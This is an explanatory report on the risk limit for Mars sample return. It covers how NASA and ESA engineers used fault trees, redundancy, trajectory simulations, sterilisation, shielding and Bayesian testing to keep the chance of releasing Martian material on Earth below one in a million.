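ESF borrowed the best available technique (BAT) approach from European pollution law to apply the principle to engineering. "Best" means the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" means that the technique is technically and economically viable for an industry to use. "Technique" covers both a plant's equipment and how people run and maintain the plant.

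ESF also considered the radiation protection rule of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Both ALARA and BAT weigh extra protection against its cost, but ALARA relies on knowing how much harm a given dose does. BAT focuses on reducing how much pollution the source releases, so it still works when nobody knows what the pollution would do.

On its own, however, BAT would allow a poor result whenever nothing better was available at a reasonable cost. If the best affordable container had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking, a mission that used it would comply. ESF therefore added a hard cap of one in a million on the chance of a release. If existing technology could not meet the cap, engineers would have to develop technology that did.

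ESF wanted the cap and BAT to work together. Under BAT, a team that had reduced the probability of a release to 0.9 in a million would still have to make any further improvement that was cheap and effective. It would also have to limit the size of any release. The European standard kept the cap but mentions BAT only in its allowance for larger particles. Its clause on Mars samples does not require a team that has met the cap to reduce the risk further.

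### Limiting the release because nobody can estimate the harm

The cap applies to releases and leaves out their consequences because releases are the part of the risk that engineers can calculate. ESF explains this with Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's 1981 definition of risk, which has three parts: what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

ESF contrasts this with better-understood hazards. Scientists know what the insecticide DDT does to people and wildlife, so governments could restrict it by treaty and still allow it against malaria, where the benefits can outweigh the harm. Scientists knew less about the long-term effects of mobile phones, but they knew which disease to look for, a type of brain cancer, and what studies to run. They don't know whether Mars has any organisms, let alone how one would do damage. Doctors isolate an unknown and deadly germ at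 the highest level until they know more, and ESF recommended treating Martian samples the same way.

For a release to do serious harm, the escaped material would have to contain an organism or something like a virus, which would then have to survive, reproduce, spread and do damage. The chance of harm after a release is the product of the chances of these five steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. If every step had a one in four chance, the chance of harm would be about one in 1,000. If every step had a one in ten chance, it would be one in 100,000. These inputs are only illustrations. There is no evidence for choosing between them, and a single organism well suited to Earth could make several of the steps likely at once.

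Blocking the release stops the chain before any of these uncertainties matter. It works against organisms nobody has imagined as well as those biologists can model, which is the main advantage of using release as a stand-in for harm.

Ulysses, the solar probe powered by plutonium, shows what Mars planners are missing. Its reviewers could multiply the chance of a release by the cancer risk that would follow, because doctors already knew a good deal about what radiation does to people. They therefore had a figure for the harm itself, an added cancer risk of about 1.5 in 100 billion. For Mars the same multiplication has one known factor at best:

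P(harm) = P(release) × P(harm given release)

### What the limit would tolerate at worst

One can still multiply the chance of a release by an assumed chance that it leads to harm. The table does this for a mission that exactly meets the limit, first with harm certain and then with a one in 1,000 chance of harm. The assumed harm kills all eight billion people on Earth in one column and 1.5 million in the other. The smaller number is ESF's figure for starvation deaths after potato blight reached Ireland in 1845.

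| P(harm given release) | P(harm) | Expected deaths if everyone dies | Expected deaths if 1.5 million die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 | 1.5 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 8 | 0.0015 |

Expected deaths are an average over many imagined missions. In the top row, nobody would die in 999,999 missions out of a million, and everyone would die in the remaining one, for an average of 8,000 deaths. A one in a million lifetime risk of cancer would cause the same number of cancers across the world's population, but most people would regard the two risks very differently. The average also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and someone who counts those lives would want a much lower limit.

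If a release were certain to kill all 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of release would mean an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. No government would knowingly approve a scientific mission with that toll, so the low chance of release would not be enough to justify the standard. The expected toll falls below one death only if a release has less than a one in 8,000 chance of killing everyone.

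Nearly all the experts who have studied the matter think the probability of harm is far lower than that. ESF says that nobody can estimate this probability as a frequency, because there are no past cases to count, but that one can call the risk low as "a consensus of the beliefs of the experts". The rule therefore depends on an engineering calculation for the release and on expert opinion for everything after it.

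ESF cited simulations of known germs escaping from a high-security laboratory in Boston, taken from a risk assessment for the lab. Each simulation began with a single unnoticed infection. With the SARS coronavirus, the first person infected at least one other in 38% of runs, and 1,000 or more people caught the virus in 0.2%. With the 1918 influenza virus, outbreaks reached 1,000 people in 4% of runs and almost never reached 10,000.

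This suggests that even a germ well adapted to humans often fails to spread far, so a value of 1 for harm after a release is probably much too pessimistic. But the model covered one city and assumed that doctors would respond with drugs, vaccines and isolation, whereas the real 1918 virus infected hundreds of millions of people. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about the rare, very large outbreaks that contribute most to the sum. They also cover only human disease, so they are little help in estimating harm to ecosystems, where a local release can spread widely. ESF gives the example of the myxoma virus, which killed 90% of the wild rabbits within two years of its release on a single French estate in 1952.

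### Is the rule too strict or too lax?

Robert Zubrin, the aerospace engineer who founded the Mars Society, has long argued that the danger is imaginary. Martian rocks have been falling to Earth for billions of years, so in his view any organism that could survive the trip has already made it. He also argues that germs evolve alongside their hosts, and Mars has no animals or plants for germs to adapt to.

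ESF accepts much of the argument about hosts. Germs that infect people must grow at 37 °C, while Mars seldom gets above 20 °C. Environmental microbes with no animal host rarely cause disease, and when they do, the disease requires a large dose and does not spread from person to person. ESF concluded that a Martian microbe capable of causing human disease was "exceedingly unlikely". That still leaves the risk of ecological damage, because an organism does not need a host to compete with Earth's microbes for food or space.

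The argument from meteorites is less secure, because the National Research Council found in 2009 that nobody knows whether a microbe could survive the natural journey. Even if some can, a mission might collect one that could not. Regulators also generally hold human activities to tighter limits than natural hazards, because people can choose not to carry out those activities. By one estimate that ESF cites, an asteroid the size of the one that flattened the Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908 hits an urban area about once every 100,000 years. That yearly chance is about 1,000 times the average yearly chance that the Mars limit allows.

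The disagreement is over how likely a release would be to cause harm. Suppose a mission cut its chance of a release from one in 10,000 to one in a million. If a release had a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the cut would prevent about 790 expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of engineering. If that chance were one in a billion, the cut would prevent less than a thousandth of an expected death, and the money would do more good almost anywhere else. Zubrin's position makes sense for someone confident that the chance is near the lower figure. The Council's phrase "not demonstrably zero" could describe either figure, so it doesn't refute him, but his arguments don't establish the lower one.

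Other critics think the rule allows too much risk. The International Committee Against Mars Sample Return, a campaign group, opposes bringing unsterilised samples straight to Earth and wants scientists to test them elsewhere first. Many members of the public made similar objections in 2022, when NASA invited comments on its environmental review of the mission. Some saw no reason to take even a small chance with the whole planet for research.

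Testing the samples on Mars or in space would reduce the risk on Earth. But the Council pointed out that some of the best instruments are too big, too heavy or use too much power to fly, and that samples often need complicated preparation that robots do badly. A negative result from weaker instruments might not reassure anyone. Astronauts could do the work instead, but they would eventually have to come home and could bring an organism with them. Sterilising the rocks first could destroy some of the evidence scientists want, and would still leave the doubt about unfamiliar forms of life.

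These replies show that the alternatives are costly and imperfect, but they don't show that people who would gain little from the science should accept the risk. ESF's own review of the psychology of risk explains why many might not. People worry most about risks that they did not choose and cannot escape, that come from human activity, and that scientists poorly understand. The risk from a Mars sample has all of these features. ESF did not treat this worry as merely irrational, and it advised agencies to be open about how they reach their decisions.

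Kelly writes that whether a risk is acceptable is for the people exposed to it, or their health officials, to judge, and that science cannot settle the question for them. If a Martian organism could spread, everyone on Earth would be exposed to the risk, but a European workshop and an American comment period can reach very few of them.

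## How do engineers show that a returning spacecraft meets the limit?

No space agency has brought a sample back from Mars, so nobody has had to defend a claim that a real landing meets the one-in-a-million limit. The NASA–ESA campaign came closest, with engineers who spent years on the problem before the agencies gave up the design. They calculated the probability of a release and also tried to design the spacecraft so that no single failure or pair of failures could cause one. They relied more on the second approach than the wording of the limit would suggest.

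### Four hazards, two agencies

Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich list the four hazards that NASA and ESA divided between them in a memorandum of understanding:

- The orbiter accidentally enters the Earth–Moon system with harmful matter on board (ESA).
- The orbiter or the entry capsule sheds harmful matter from hardware that engineers deliberately left uncontained (NASA).
- Supposedly contained matter escapes on the way to Earth, or while the capsule is entering the atmosphere and landing (NASA).
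- Supposedly contained matter escapes after the landing (NASA).

Cataldo, Affentranger and colleagues (2023) report in *The Planetary Protection Strategy of Mars Sample Return's Earth Return Orbiter Mission* that each agency applied its own rules to the parts it supplied. ESA's parts had to meet the one-in-a-million limit. NASA had more freedom. Clement (2025), an engineer on the NASA side, explains in *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance* that NASA's technical standard treats a release probability below one in a million "for each phase" as acceptable but does not require it.

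ESA's hazard was the easiest of the four to put into numbers. In *Planetary Protection impact on the trajectory design of the MSR-ERO mission*, Rocchi, Sanchez Perez and Affentranger (2024) treated it as certain that the orbiter was contaminated, that the Martian material on it was alive, and that the material would spread if the orbiter touched Earth's biosphere. They then had to determine only whether the chance of the orbiter hitting Earth within 100 years was below one in a million. These assumptions are very cautious, and they replace three questions that nobody can answer with one about orbits and spacecraft reliability, which engineers know how to study.

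### From a diagram to a probability

ESA's PRA had three steps. The engineers first drew an event sequence diagram, a flow chart of everything that could lead to a release. One path might begin with the main computer failing after the capsule has separated. The diagram then branches on whether the backup computer takes over and whether the orbiter steers away from Earth, and each branch ends with the orbiter either safely past Earth or in the atmosphere.

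They then built fault trees to find the probability of moving from one event to the next. A fault tree works from the top down, as NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* explains. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top, such as "no thrust", and works out which part failures or human errors could cause it. Logic gates join these basic events. With an AND gate, all the events below it must happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. With an OR gate, any one of the events is enough, so the analyst adds their probabilities, which is nearly exact when the probabilities are small.

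Finally, a reliability analysis estimated the probability of each basic event from records of how often components have failed. Multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding the results gives the chance of a release. The tools came from the nuclear industry, according to Cataldo's slides for the 2023 paper.

The team planned to keep updating the PRA during the flight. Before each major event, controllers would check the health of the spacecraft and its payload and decide whether to continue.

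### Why three failures

Alongside the PRA, the engineers did a hazard analysis. They listed the ways the orbiter or any piece of it could enter Earth's biosphere, chose a control to prevent each one, and decided how to verify that the control worked. They recorded this in hazard reports, which had to show that the design was two-fault tolerant, meaning that a release would require three independent failures or errors.

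This was hardest to achieve at the end of the journey. The orbiter had to aim at Earth to deliver the capsule and then turn away, so ESA classed the avoidance manoeuvre, the release of the capsule and the final disposal manoeuvre as safety-critical. Cataldo and colleagues write that the orbiter, as it stood on the launch pad, could suffer any two failures or operator errors and still be able to release the capsule and steer away. It had two computers, and the second monitored it for faults and could take control automatically. For the last few days, ESA planned round-the-clock coverage by two networks of ground stations and a backup control centre away from the main one in Darmstadt.

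Reviewers can check fault tolerance much more easily than a tiny probability. They can suppose that any two parts of the design have failed and see whether the orbiter can still get away. But counting failures is not enough, because three unreliable parts may be worse than one good one. Three parts that each fail one time in ten will all fail about once in 1,000 missions. ESA therefore required both a failure count and a probability calculation.

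The words "on the launch pad" matter because a spacecraft can also use up its fault tolerance during a six-year mission. According to Rocchi and colleagues, if the orbiter could no longer survive one more failure in its safety-critical systems on the way home, it would wait a limited time for instructions. If none came, it would carry out a stored manoeuvre to move to a safer orbit, and the samples would be lost.

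Engineers cannot design the orbiter so that every accident requires three failures. A structural break or a space debris strike in the wrong place can be enough on its own. For structural failure, ESA relied on a robust design and on verifying the flight hardware, and for debris it relied on verifying that a collision was improbable. The hazard reports had to document these exceptions too. The calculated probability matters most in these cases because the orbiter has no backup structure.

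### When one cause defeats every barrier

The word "independent" does a great deal of work in all of this. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that three barriers stand between Martian dust and Earth, and that each fails once in 100 missions. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

which exactly meets the limit. Now suppose that 5% of the first barrier's failures have a cause that also defeats the other two, such as a faulty batch of seals used in all three. The chance of losing everything is then at least

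0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the limit. A fourth barrier would hardly help if the same cause could defeat it as well. To bring the shared part down to one in a million, no more than one in 10,000 of the first barrier's failures could have such a cause, and it is difficult to see what records could establish that.

NASA guidance on PRA lists common-cause failure as a separate type of event, alongside hardware failure, human error and software error. Once engineers identify a shared cause, they can include it in the fault tree and remove it from the design, for instance by using different kinds of seal. Shared causes that nobody has thought of are missing from both the tree and the total.

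### Accidents in which nothing breaks

ESA's independent safety panel was also concerned that the project's methods might overlook some routes to a release. The project had used fault trees and another traditional method, failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each part of a system failed. Both methods were developed for electromechanical systems, whereas the orbiter was a complex spacecraft run by computers. The panel brought in outside safety engineers to do a second hazard analysis using Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Rising and Leveson (2018) had already applied to rockets in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*.

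STPA treats an accident as a loss of control, whether or not a part has broken. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, including software and people on the ground. For every command, they ask what would happen if it never came, came when it was unsafe, came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stopped too soon, or went on too long.

The orbiter could stay on course for Earth even with every thruster, valve and computer working as designed. For example, the software might end the avoidance manoeuvre early because somebody had entered the wrong mass for the spacecraft. A fault tree could include that mistake only if its author had thought of it. STPA gives analysts a systematic way to look for such cases.

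But STPA doesn't produce probabilities. If it reveals a new route to a release, engineers can change the design to block that route, but they can't simply add it to the PRA's total. The panel's decision to commission an STPA suggests that the experts thought the PRA might have missed something.

### Keeping the orbiter away from Earth for a century

A probability of one in a million is easiest to calculate for the orbiter's path, because the motion of a spacecraft under gravity is very well understood and ESA could simulate it many times. Rocchi and colleagues ran several million to tens of millions of simulated flights at a time, each with slightly different errors in position, engine performance and the pressure of sunlight, and counted how many hit Earth.

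The plan was for the orbiter to approach Earth in steps, first aiming to miss it by 160,000 km. Small manoeuvres 90, 60 and 30 days before arrival would reduce the miss to 40,000 km, then 5,000 km, then 1,600 km. If the orbiter failed at any stage, its remaining errors would be too small to carry it straight into Earth. This precaution required less than 30 metres per second of extra manoeuvring.

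A dead orbiter that missed Earth could still return years later, because Earth's gravity would bend its path and some of the resulting orbits meet Earth again. The table gives the chance of an impact within 100 years if the orbiter failed while approaching Earth, first with no disposal manoeuvre and then with the best one the team tested.

| When the orbiter fails | No disposal manoeuvre | Best disposal manoeuvre |
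|---|---|---|
| Before the 90-day manoeuvre | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| 90 to 60 days before arrival | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| 60 to 30 days before arrival | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| From 30 days until it aims at Earth | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |

Several of these figures are well above one in a million, but they apply only if the orbiter has already failed. The overall risk is the chance of a failure multiplied by the chance that the failure leads to an impact. In the last row, with no disposal manoeuvre, the chance of losing the spacecraft in those few weeks would have to be below about one in 870 to meet the limit, even if nothing else added to the risk.

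Once the orbiter aims at Earth, the second factor rises to 1. For about four days, or five and a half if the release is delayed, the orbiter will hit Earth unless it steers away. No choice of trajectory can reduce the risk during this time, so the chance of losing the ability to steer away must itself be below one in a million. This is why so much of the redundancy served the manoeuvre that turns the orbiter away from Earth.

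Even after a successful escape, the chance of a later impact over the century was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 without further adjustment. In one simulated case, the orbiter ended up orbiting the Sun nine times every 11 years, which led to many impacts about 11 years later. Changing the avoidance manoeuvre by half a metre per second cut the risk about a hundredfold, to around one in 100,000, still ten times the limit. In most cases, the orbiter needed another manoeuvre four days after passing Earth. With that, the team could always find an orbit that met the limit, provided the spacecraft was still working.

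### Sealing in, sterilising and leaving behind

NASA's three hazards were about the material itself. The programme recognised that it could not apply a probabilistic standard "with high certainty across all phases", Clement reports. It planned to make its argument in an assurance case, which is NASA's term for a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence for each part had to meet one of three standards:

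- Where analysis alone could settle the matter, as with stray dust, the engineers would aim for a very low probability of release, such as 10⁻⁸. The wide margin allowed for errors in the analysis.
- Where they could physically contain the material, they would show by ordinary engineering that the containers survived selected extreme landings, ones so unlikely that their probability was about 10⁻⁶.
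- Where mass or the environment ruled out both, they would use the best available technology.

Cataldo divides the physical methods of breaking the chain of contact into containment ("lock up"), sterilisation ("inactivation") and particle control ("leave behind"). The engineers found five main paths by which Martian particles could reach Earth's biosphere and built a physical model to follow them. To control the particles, they narrowed the gaps between parts so that a grain would have to bounce many times to get through, and used layers of insulation as barriers.

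*Biological safety in the context of backward planetary protection* (Craven, Winters and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier NASA directive that required a sealed sample container with a second, fail-safe layer around it. In the 2023 design, the container that held the tubes became the first containment layer, so the design needed only one more vessel inside the entry capsule.

The biggest design change was to treat dust on the outside of the container with ultraviolet light instead of heat, as NASA had first planned. The light would be at least three times as intense as sunlight in the same band, and the container would pass the lamps on its way to the clean side of the spacecraft. Cataldo and colleagues define the target as particles of 0.05 μm or larger. The European standard sets the size at 0.01 μm and accepts 0.05 μm only as a fallback.

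NASA asked independent experts to review the change, which they called a major departure from past recommendations and international standards. In *Independent Scientific Review of Biological Assumptions and Planned Ultraviolet Treatment*, Nagaraja, Domagal-Goldman and colleagues found the approach scientifically sound, but with conditions. The project's model predicted up to 36 milligrams of Martian dust on the container, at about two particles per square centimetre. If the dust piled up more thickly, the upper grains could shade microbes underneath from the ultraviolet light. The reviewers therefore wanted an independent check of the dust model, a sensor to confirm in flight that the lamps were working, and a contingency plan in case they weren't.

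They also supported tests to find the dose that would kill all but one in a million of the hardiest microbes. That figure is the share of microbes that would survive, not the chance of a release. The tests would have to use organisms from Earth, so the doubt about unfamiliar forms of life would remain. The experts described by Craven and colleagues thought Martian life would probably share our basic chemistry, and Nagaraja and colleagues accepted a similar working assumption.

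By 2025 NASA had a simpler idea, which was to keep the outside of the container clean from the start. In the lander design that Clement describes, this would break the chain of contact before the samples reached Mars orbit. If it worked, there would be much less dust to sterilize.

### Shielding the capsule from meteoroids

A grain of space dust could damage the capsule's heat shield years before it was needed. NASA planned to cover the shield with a layered screen until shortly before entry, and to estimate the remaining risk from tests and simulations.

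*Overview of Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris Analysis Process for Mars Sample Return*, by McKown, Needels and colleagues, describes 30 test shots that NASA fired at candidate screens in 2022. The guns reached only about 7 km/s, and meteoroids can be much faster, so the engineers used computer models for impacts at higher speeds. From these they derived equations for the smallest particle that would do critical damage at each speed, and combined them with a model of how many meteoroids the capsule would meet. At the nose of the heat shield, they counted any hit that went halfway through as a failure, because the nose would take the force of the landing.

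The speed limit on the tests is a problem because they stopped below the speeds at which particles become harder to stop. Schonberg and Squire's *Development of Ballistic Limit Equations in Support of the Mars Sample Return* gives the results for aluminium particles hitting one of the screens. Between about 2.5 and 9 km/s, faster particles are easier to stop because they break up and melt against the outer layers. Above 9 km/s, the trend reverses and smaller particles can get through.

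The simulations reached 55 km/s and mostly agreed with the equations. But the engineers had also adjusted the equations to fit simulations, and, as Schonberg and Squire point out, the simulations depend on physical data from tests. When they wrote, the equation for the panel protecting the back of the capsule was only preliminary, and engineers had not begun work on the panel and the heat protection behind it as a combined system. In *Mars Sample Return Earth Entry System Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris Risk*, Squire, Cabrera and colleagues later examined how much the uncertainties in the meteoroid numbers and the equations affected the overall result.

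### Surviving the landing

The capsule was an unpowered blunt cone 1.2 to 1.4 metres across. It was to hit a dry lake bed in Utah, making a hole roughly as wide as itself and throwing soil up to about 15 metres. NASA chose the site partly because its flat, consistent ground made the force of the impact easier to predict.

The probability budgets that earlier studies had set for this stage were design targets, not measurements. NASA slides list a 2005 allowance of 4 × 10⁻⁷ for a capsule failure during a correctly aimed entry and a 2003 allowance of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the heat shield of a capsule without backup systems. The 2005 allowance would use up 40% of a one-in-a-million limit.

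*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification and Reliability Assessment for Mars Sample Return* (Sanderson, Braverman and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed published attempt to see whether a capsule could meet such a target. It studies one way of losing containment, in which the landing subjects the sample container to more than 3,000 times the force of gravity (3,000 g). Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had measured 15 properties of the capsule's carbon fibre and Kevlar, three to 12 times each, and then simulated 25 landings with different combinations of values for these properties. The peak force ranged from 2,474 to 2,749 g, below the danger level in every simulation.

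Twenty-five safe landings can't show that the failure rate is one in a million. The statisticians fitted a model to the simulations and used it to estimate how often the force would exceed 3,000 g. They did this twice, first with fixed values for the settings that control how strongly each material property affects the result, and then allowing for uncertainty in those settings. The figures in the August 2024 version of their paper are in failures per million landings:

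| Model settings | Median | Mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.56 | 2.55 | 0.15 to 10.89 |
| Uncertain | 0.13 | 1.16 | 0.01 to 6.97 |

Both means are above one in a million, and they cover only one cause of failure at one stage of the mission. The second median is well below one in a million. Sanderson and colleagues concluded only that the target was "conceivable" for this component, which seems fair.

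Oddly, allowing for more uncertainty made the capsule look safer. The team traced this to the assumptions they had chosen for the second model. They chose them systematically, but the choice moved the median by a factor of 12. The model's central predictions also cannot fall outside the range of the 25 simulations, so the estimated failures come entirely from the bell curve that the statisticians assumed around those predictions. They asked for more simulations, including some designed to produce dangerous forces.

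The analysis covered only natural variation in the materials. It left out cases where the capsule tumbled or landed on a surface harder than a lake bed, and it ended at landing, before the recovery team and the laboratory took over containment.

### "Not attempting an actual quantification"

Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich describe the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for ESA's orbiter as a tool for judging whether the hardware has enough redundancy and for planning what to do if a redundant part fails. They write that the PRA "is not attempting an actual quantification of the events", because adequate probabilities are hard to determine for a new mission with a new system and a new design.

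This is hard to reconcile with the European standard, which sets a maximum probability and requires a "quantitative" PRA, and even with the previous paragraph of the handbook, which describes the PRA as an attempt to quantify all the scenarios that lead to a release. The most likely explanation is that the engineers put numbers into the fault trees but trusted them mainly for comparisons. A PRA can still show that a second valve matters more than a third computer even if its total is wrong by a factor of ten.

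But a total that might be wrong by a factor of ten can't show that a mission meets the limit. It couldn't distinguish a mission with a 0.5-in-a-million chance, which would comply, from one with a two-in-a-million chance, which would not. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich write that the project was "attempting compliance" and give no overall probability for the orbiter.

ESA could defend the claim that its design would allow a release only after three independent failures, apart from some listed exceptions, and that the orbiter would spend only a few days on course for Earth. Controllers could also check the orbiter's health before it left Mars orbit and again before they aimed it at Earth, which Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich count as a strength. These protections are substantial, and reviewers can examine each one. But claiming that the design has them is different from claiming that the probability of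 a release is no more than one in a million. The design claim is weakest for debris, where ESA relied on the low probability as the safeguard.

Whether any evidence could support the stronger claim is a wider question about very small probabilities. In practice, the two agencies' approaches were more alike than their rules suggest. NASA did not have to give a single number and planned an assurance case. ESA had to give a number but relied heavily on redundancy and independent review. ESA slides on the orbiter list assurance cases, Bayesian statistics and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) tools as things the agency was investing in.

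## When may Martian samples leave containment on Earth?

The one-in-a-million limit applies for a century, and the samples would spend nearly all of that time in buildings. The European standard requires the planetary protection authority's approval before unsterilised material leaves containment. An older COSPAR rule, reprinted by ESF, required scientists to complete either a programme of life detection and biohazard testing or "a proven sterilisation process" before distributing any part of a sample. A NASA–ESA team has since worked out the tests in some detail, but it has not published the statistics behind them, and the two agencies have no laboratory in which to run them.

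### Keeping Mars in and Earth out

The recovery team would have taken the wrapped capsule from the Utah desert to a receiving facility. NASA had not chosen a site by late 2022, David reported. According to Astrobiology's *Mars Sample Return (MSR) Sample Receiving Facility (SRF) Assessment Study (MSAS)* (2025), the facility would need containment equivalent to biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), which is used for the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola.

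Biologists normally assign a germ to a containment level based on how it spreads, how ill it makes people and whether doctors can treat it. Nobody could answer those questions for a Martian organism, so the samples start at the top level. Whetsel, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez*, endorse "assured containment" for all unsterilised Martian material until scientists better understand the chance that it holds unidentified microbes.

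ESF thought the most likely cause of a release would be laboratory error or a deliberate act. That seems plausible, because the tubes stay sealed in flight and nobody can touch them. In the laboratory, people have to open the tubes, cut up the rock and pass pieces between instruments, possibly for years. Any of them could make a mistake, and a few could steal a fragment.

The facility must also keep Earth's microbes and chemicals away from the samples, which conflicts with containment. A containment laboratory normally keeps its air pressure lower than outside, so that air leaks inwards. In a sample cabinet, this would protect the staff but contaminate the rock. A clean room keeps its pressure higher than outside, so that dirt stays out.

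One proposed solution is a double-walled isolator, a sealed cabinet with a gap between its inner and outer walls. In principle, if engineers keep the gap at a lower pressure than both the cabinet and the room, a leak in either wall will flow into the gap. *Isolator/Glovebox Technical Challenges For The Curation Of Samples Returned From Mars* (Cowing, 2026) describes a test model built by engineers in the UK. The model adds a third pressure barrier to the protection of a Class III cabinet, the gas-tight type in which staff work through attached gloves.

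The test model is for trying out the double wall. A working facility would also have to let staff move rock in and out, analyse it and store it without compromising containment or cleanliness. The design would sit inside a biosafety level 3 or 4 laboratory, and the choice of building is still open.

Sessions, Magnabosco and colleagues (2025) warn in *Planning considerations related to contamination control* that contamination from Earth could be mistaken for a Martian signal or hide a real one. A false signal would keep harmless rock in containment, while a hidden one could lead to the release of dangerous rock. The Perseverance rover collected the samples under strict contamination limits, but the agencies had not set any for the samples' time on Earth, so the panel recommended some.

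### From testing for harm to testing for life

COSPAR published a sample safety assessment framework in 2022. NASA slides by Harrington describe its purpose as evaluating whether the samples contain Martian life that could get into Earth's environment. Specialists from NASA, ESA, universities and industry then spent about a year, until August 2024, turning the framework into a protocol. *Mars sample return campaign* (McDonnell, Teece and colleagues), published in May 2026, presents the biological part of that protocol.

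The team defined a biological hazard as a "biologically active Martian agent of organic origin capable of causing substantial harm" to any part of Earth's biosphere. This covers an organism that crowds out an Earth species as well as one that causes disease. The protocol looks for organic molecules that suggest recent biology, rather than testing for harm, and treats any that did not come from Earth as a potential hazard. The team chose this approach because nobody could expose every species on Earth to a sample, and because it found no test or series of tests that could rule out extraterrestrial microbes directly.

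Signs of life therefore serve as a proxy for harm, much as an escaped particle does in the release limit. Using this proxy is cautious as long as the tests can detect Martian life.

The protocol has three steps:

1. Scientists measure how much the rock varies within each tube and between tubes. They use this to decide how many subsamples they need for the results to be representative.
2. They compare the organic molecules in each subsample with the "abiotic baseline", meaning the chemistry they would expect on Mars without life.
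3. If the second step turns up evidence of life, they work out whether it is ancient or recent, and whether it came from Mars or Earth.

Teece, Beaty and colleagues (2025) detail the second step in *The abiotic background as a central component*. Life on Earth builds its membranes, proteins and genes from a fairly small set of molecules, whereas chemistry without life tends to produce a wider mixture. A sample with unusually large amounts of a few molecules would therefore stand out, even if Earth life doesn't use those molecules. The method still assumes that Martian life is carbon-based and built from its own limited set of molecules.

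In the third step, how far the molecules have broken down indicates their age. Radiation and oxidising chemistry on the Martian surface destroy proteins and nucleic acids such as DNA quickly in geological terms, so ancient remains should consist of small fragments, or of fats reduced to simple hydrocarbons. Long chains with their reactive parts intact would point to something recent.

Scientists would check whether a signal came from Earth by comparing it with records of the microbes and chemicals on the spacecraft before launch. If that was inconclusive, they would read the sequence of any DNA-like or protein-like chains directly. The team ruled out PCR, the usual way of copying DNA until there is enough to study, because it depends on the building blocks of Earth's DNA and could also multiply contamination.

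Unless scientists copy the DNA first, they may have very little to read. McDonnell and colleagues think instruments may need to detect as little as half a picogram (half a trillionth of a gram) of DNA per gram of rock. An *E. coli* bacterium contains about 0.005 picograms, so this is roughly 100 bacteria per gram. One current sequencing method can identify species from about two picograms. At half a picogram per gram, scientists would have to extract all the DNA from four grams of rock to get that much, and a whole sample weighs only 10 to 25 grams. In practice, some of the DNA would stay stuck to the minerals.

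### Which results count as safe?

| What the scientists find | What happens to the sample |
|---|---|
| Only molecules that chemistry without life can explain | They may release it if the statistical model puts the risk below the threshold |
| Ancient life, with no sign of anything viable | They may class it as non-hazardous, within a stated statistical confidence |
| Life that came from Earth | It may need no further hazard testing |
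| Recent life that is not definitely from Earth | They hold it in containment for review |
| A sequence that matches nothing in the databases | They may have to treat it as hazardous until someone proves otherwise |

The sample can therefore pass even if it contains a fossil of Martian life. The team reasons that ancient remains are very unlikely to be active or able to reproduce.

The third row is riskier than it looks, because scientists could mistake a Martian microbe for contamination. Rocks have travelled between Mars and Earth, so life on the two planets could have a common origin, and a Martian microbe might have DNA much like that of an Earth microbe. McDonnell and colleagues recognise that the two could be hard to tell apart. Records of what was on the spacecraft help, because a microbe that closely matches one from the clean room where engineers built the rover is much more likely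 to have come from Earth than from Mars.

### How many clean subsamples are enough?

Scientists cannot test all of a rock and still have some left to study, so they have to infer from clean pieces that the rest is clean. The protocol makes this inference with Bayesian statistics. Scientists start with a probability that the sample contains living Martian organisms, based on what they know about Mars, and lower it with each clean result. They can release the sample once the probability falls below a threshold.

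The team's statistician describes the design in a talk abstract, *Mars Sample Return MSR mission Bayesian statistics for planetary protection* (Cressie, 2025). The best number of subsamples per tube depends on a risk threshold chosen in advance, such as "one in a million", and on three other quantities in the design. Cressie finds this number by simulating the testing many times. In January, NASA (2026) listed the statistics paper as planned, and in May, McDonnell and colleagues still cited the work as unpublished.

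A much simpler model than the team's shows what the answer depends on. Let *p* be the starting probability that a tube contains living Martian organisms. Let *d* be the chance that one subsample reveals them if they are there, which requires both that the piece contains some and that the instruments notice. If the subsamples are independent, the probability that the tube contains life after *n* clean results is

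p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

The table gives the number of clean subsamples needed to bring this down to one in a million.

| Starting probability of life in the tube | If each subsample has a 50% chance of revealing it | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17 | 111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 66 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 22 |

At a tenth of a gram each, 66 subsamples would use 6.6 grams, more than half of a small sample, while ten would use only one gram. Smith and McDonnell (2025), in *Mars Sample Return: Risk Management & Sample Safety Assessment*, reported that the protocol would not need an excessive amount of rock. That may well be right, but other scientists cannot check it until the statistics are published.

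The starting probability strongly affects how much testing is needed, and it has to come from expert judgement because the samples are still on Mars. Someone who started below one in a million could release the rock without testing it, while someone who started at one in ten would want far more tests than the rock could support. An agency using this method would need to settle the starting probability before anyone saw the results, and preferably have it reviewed by people with no stake in releasing the samples.

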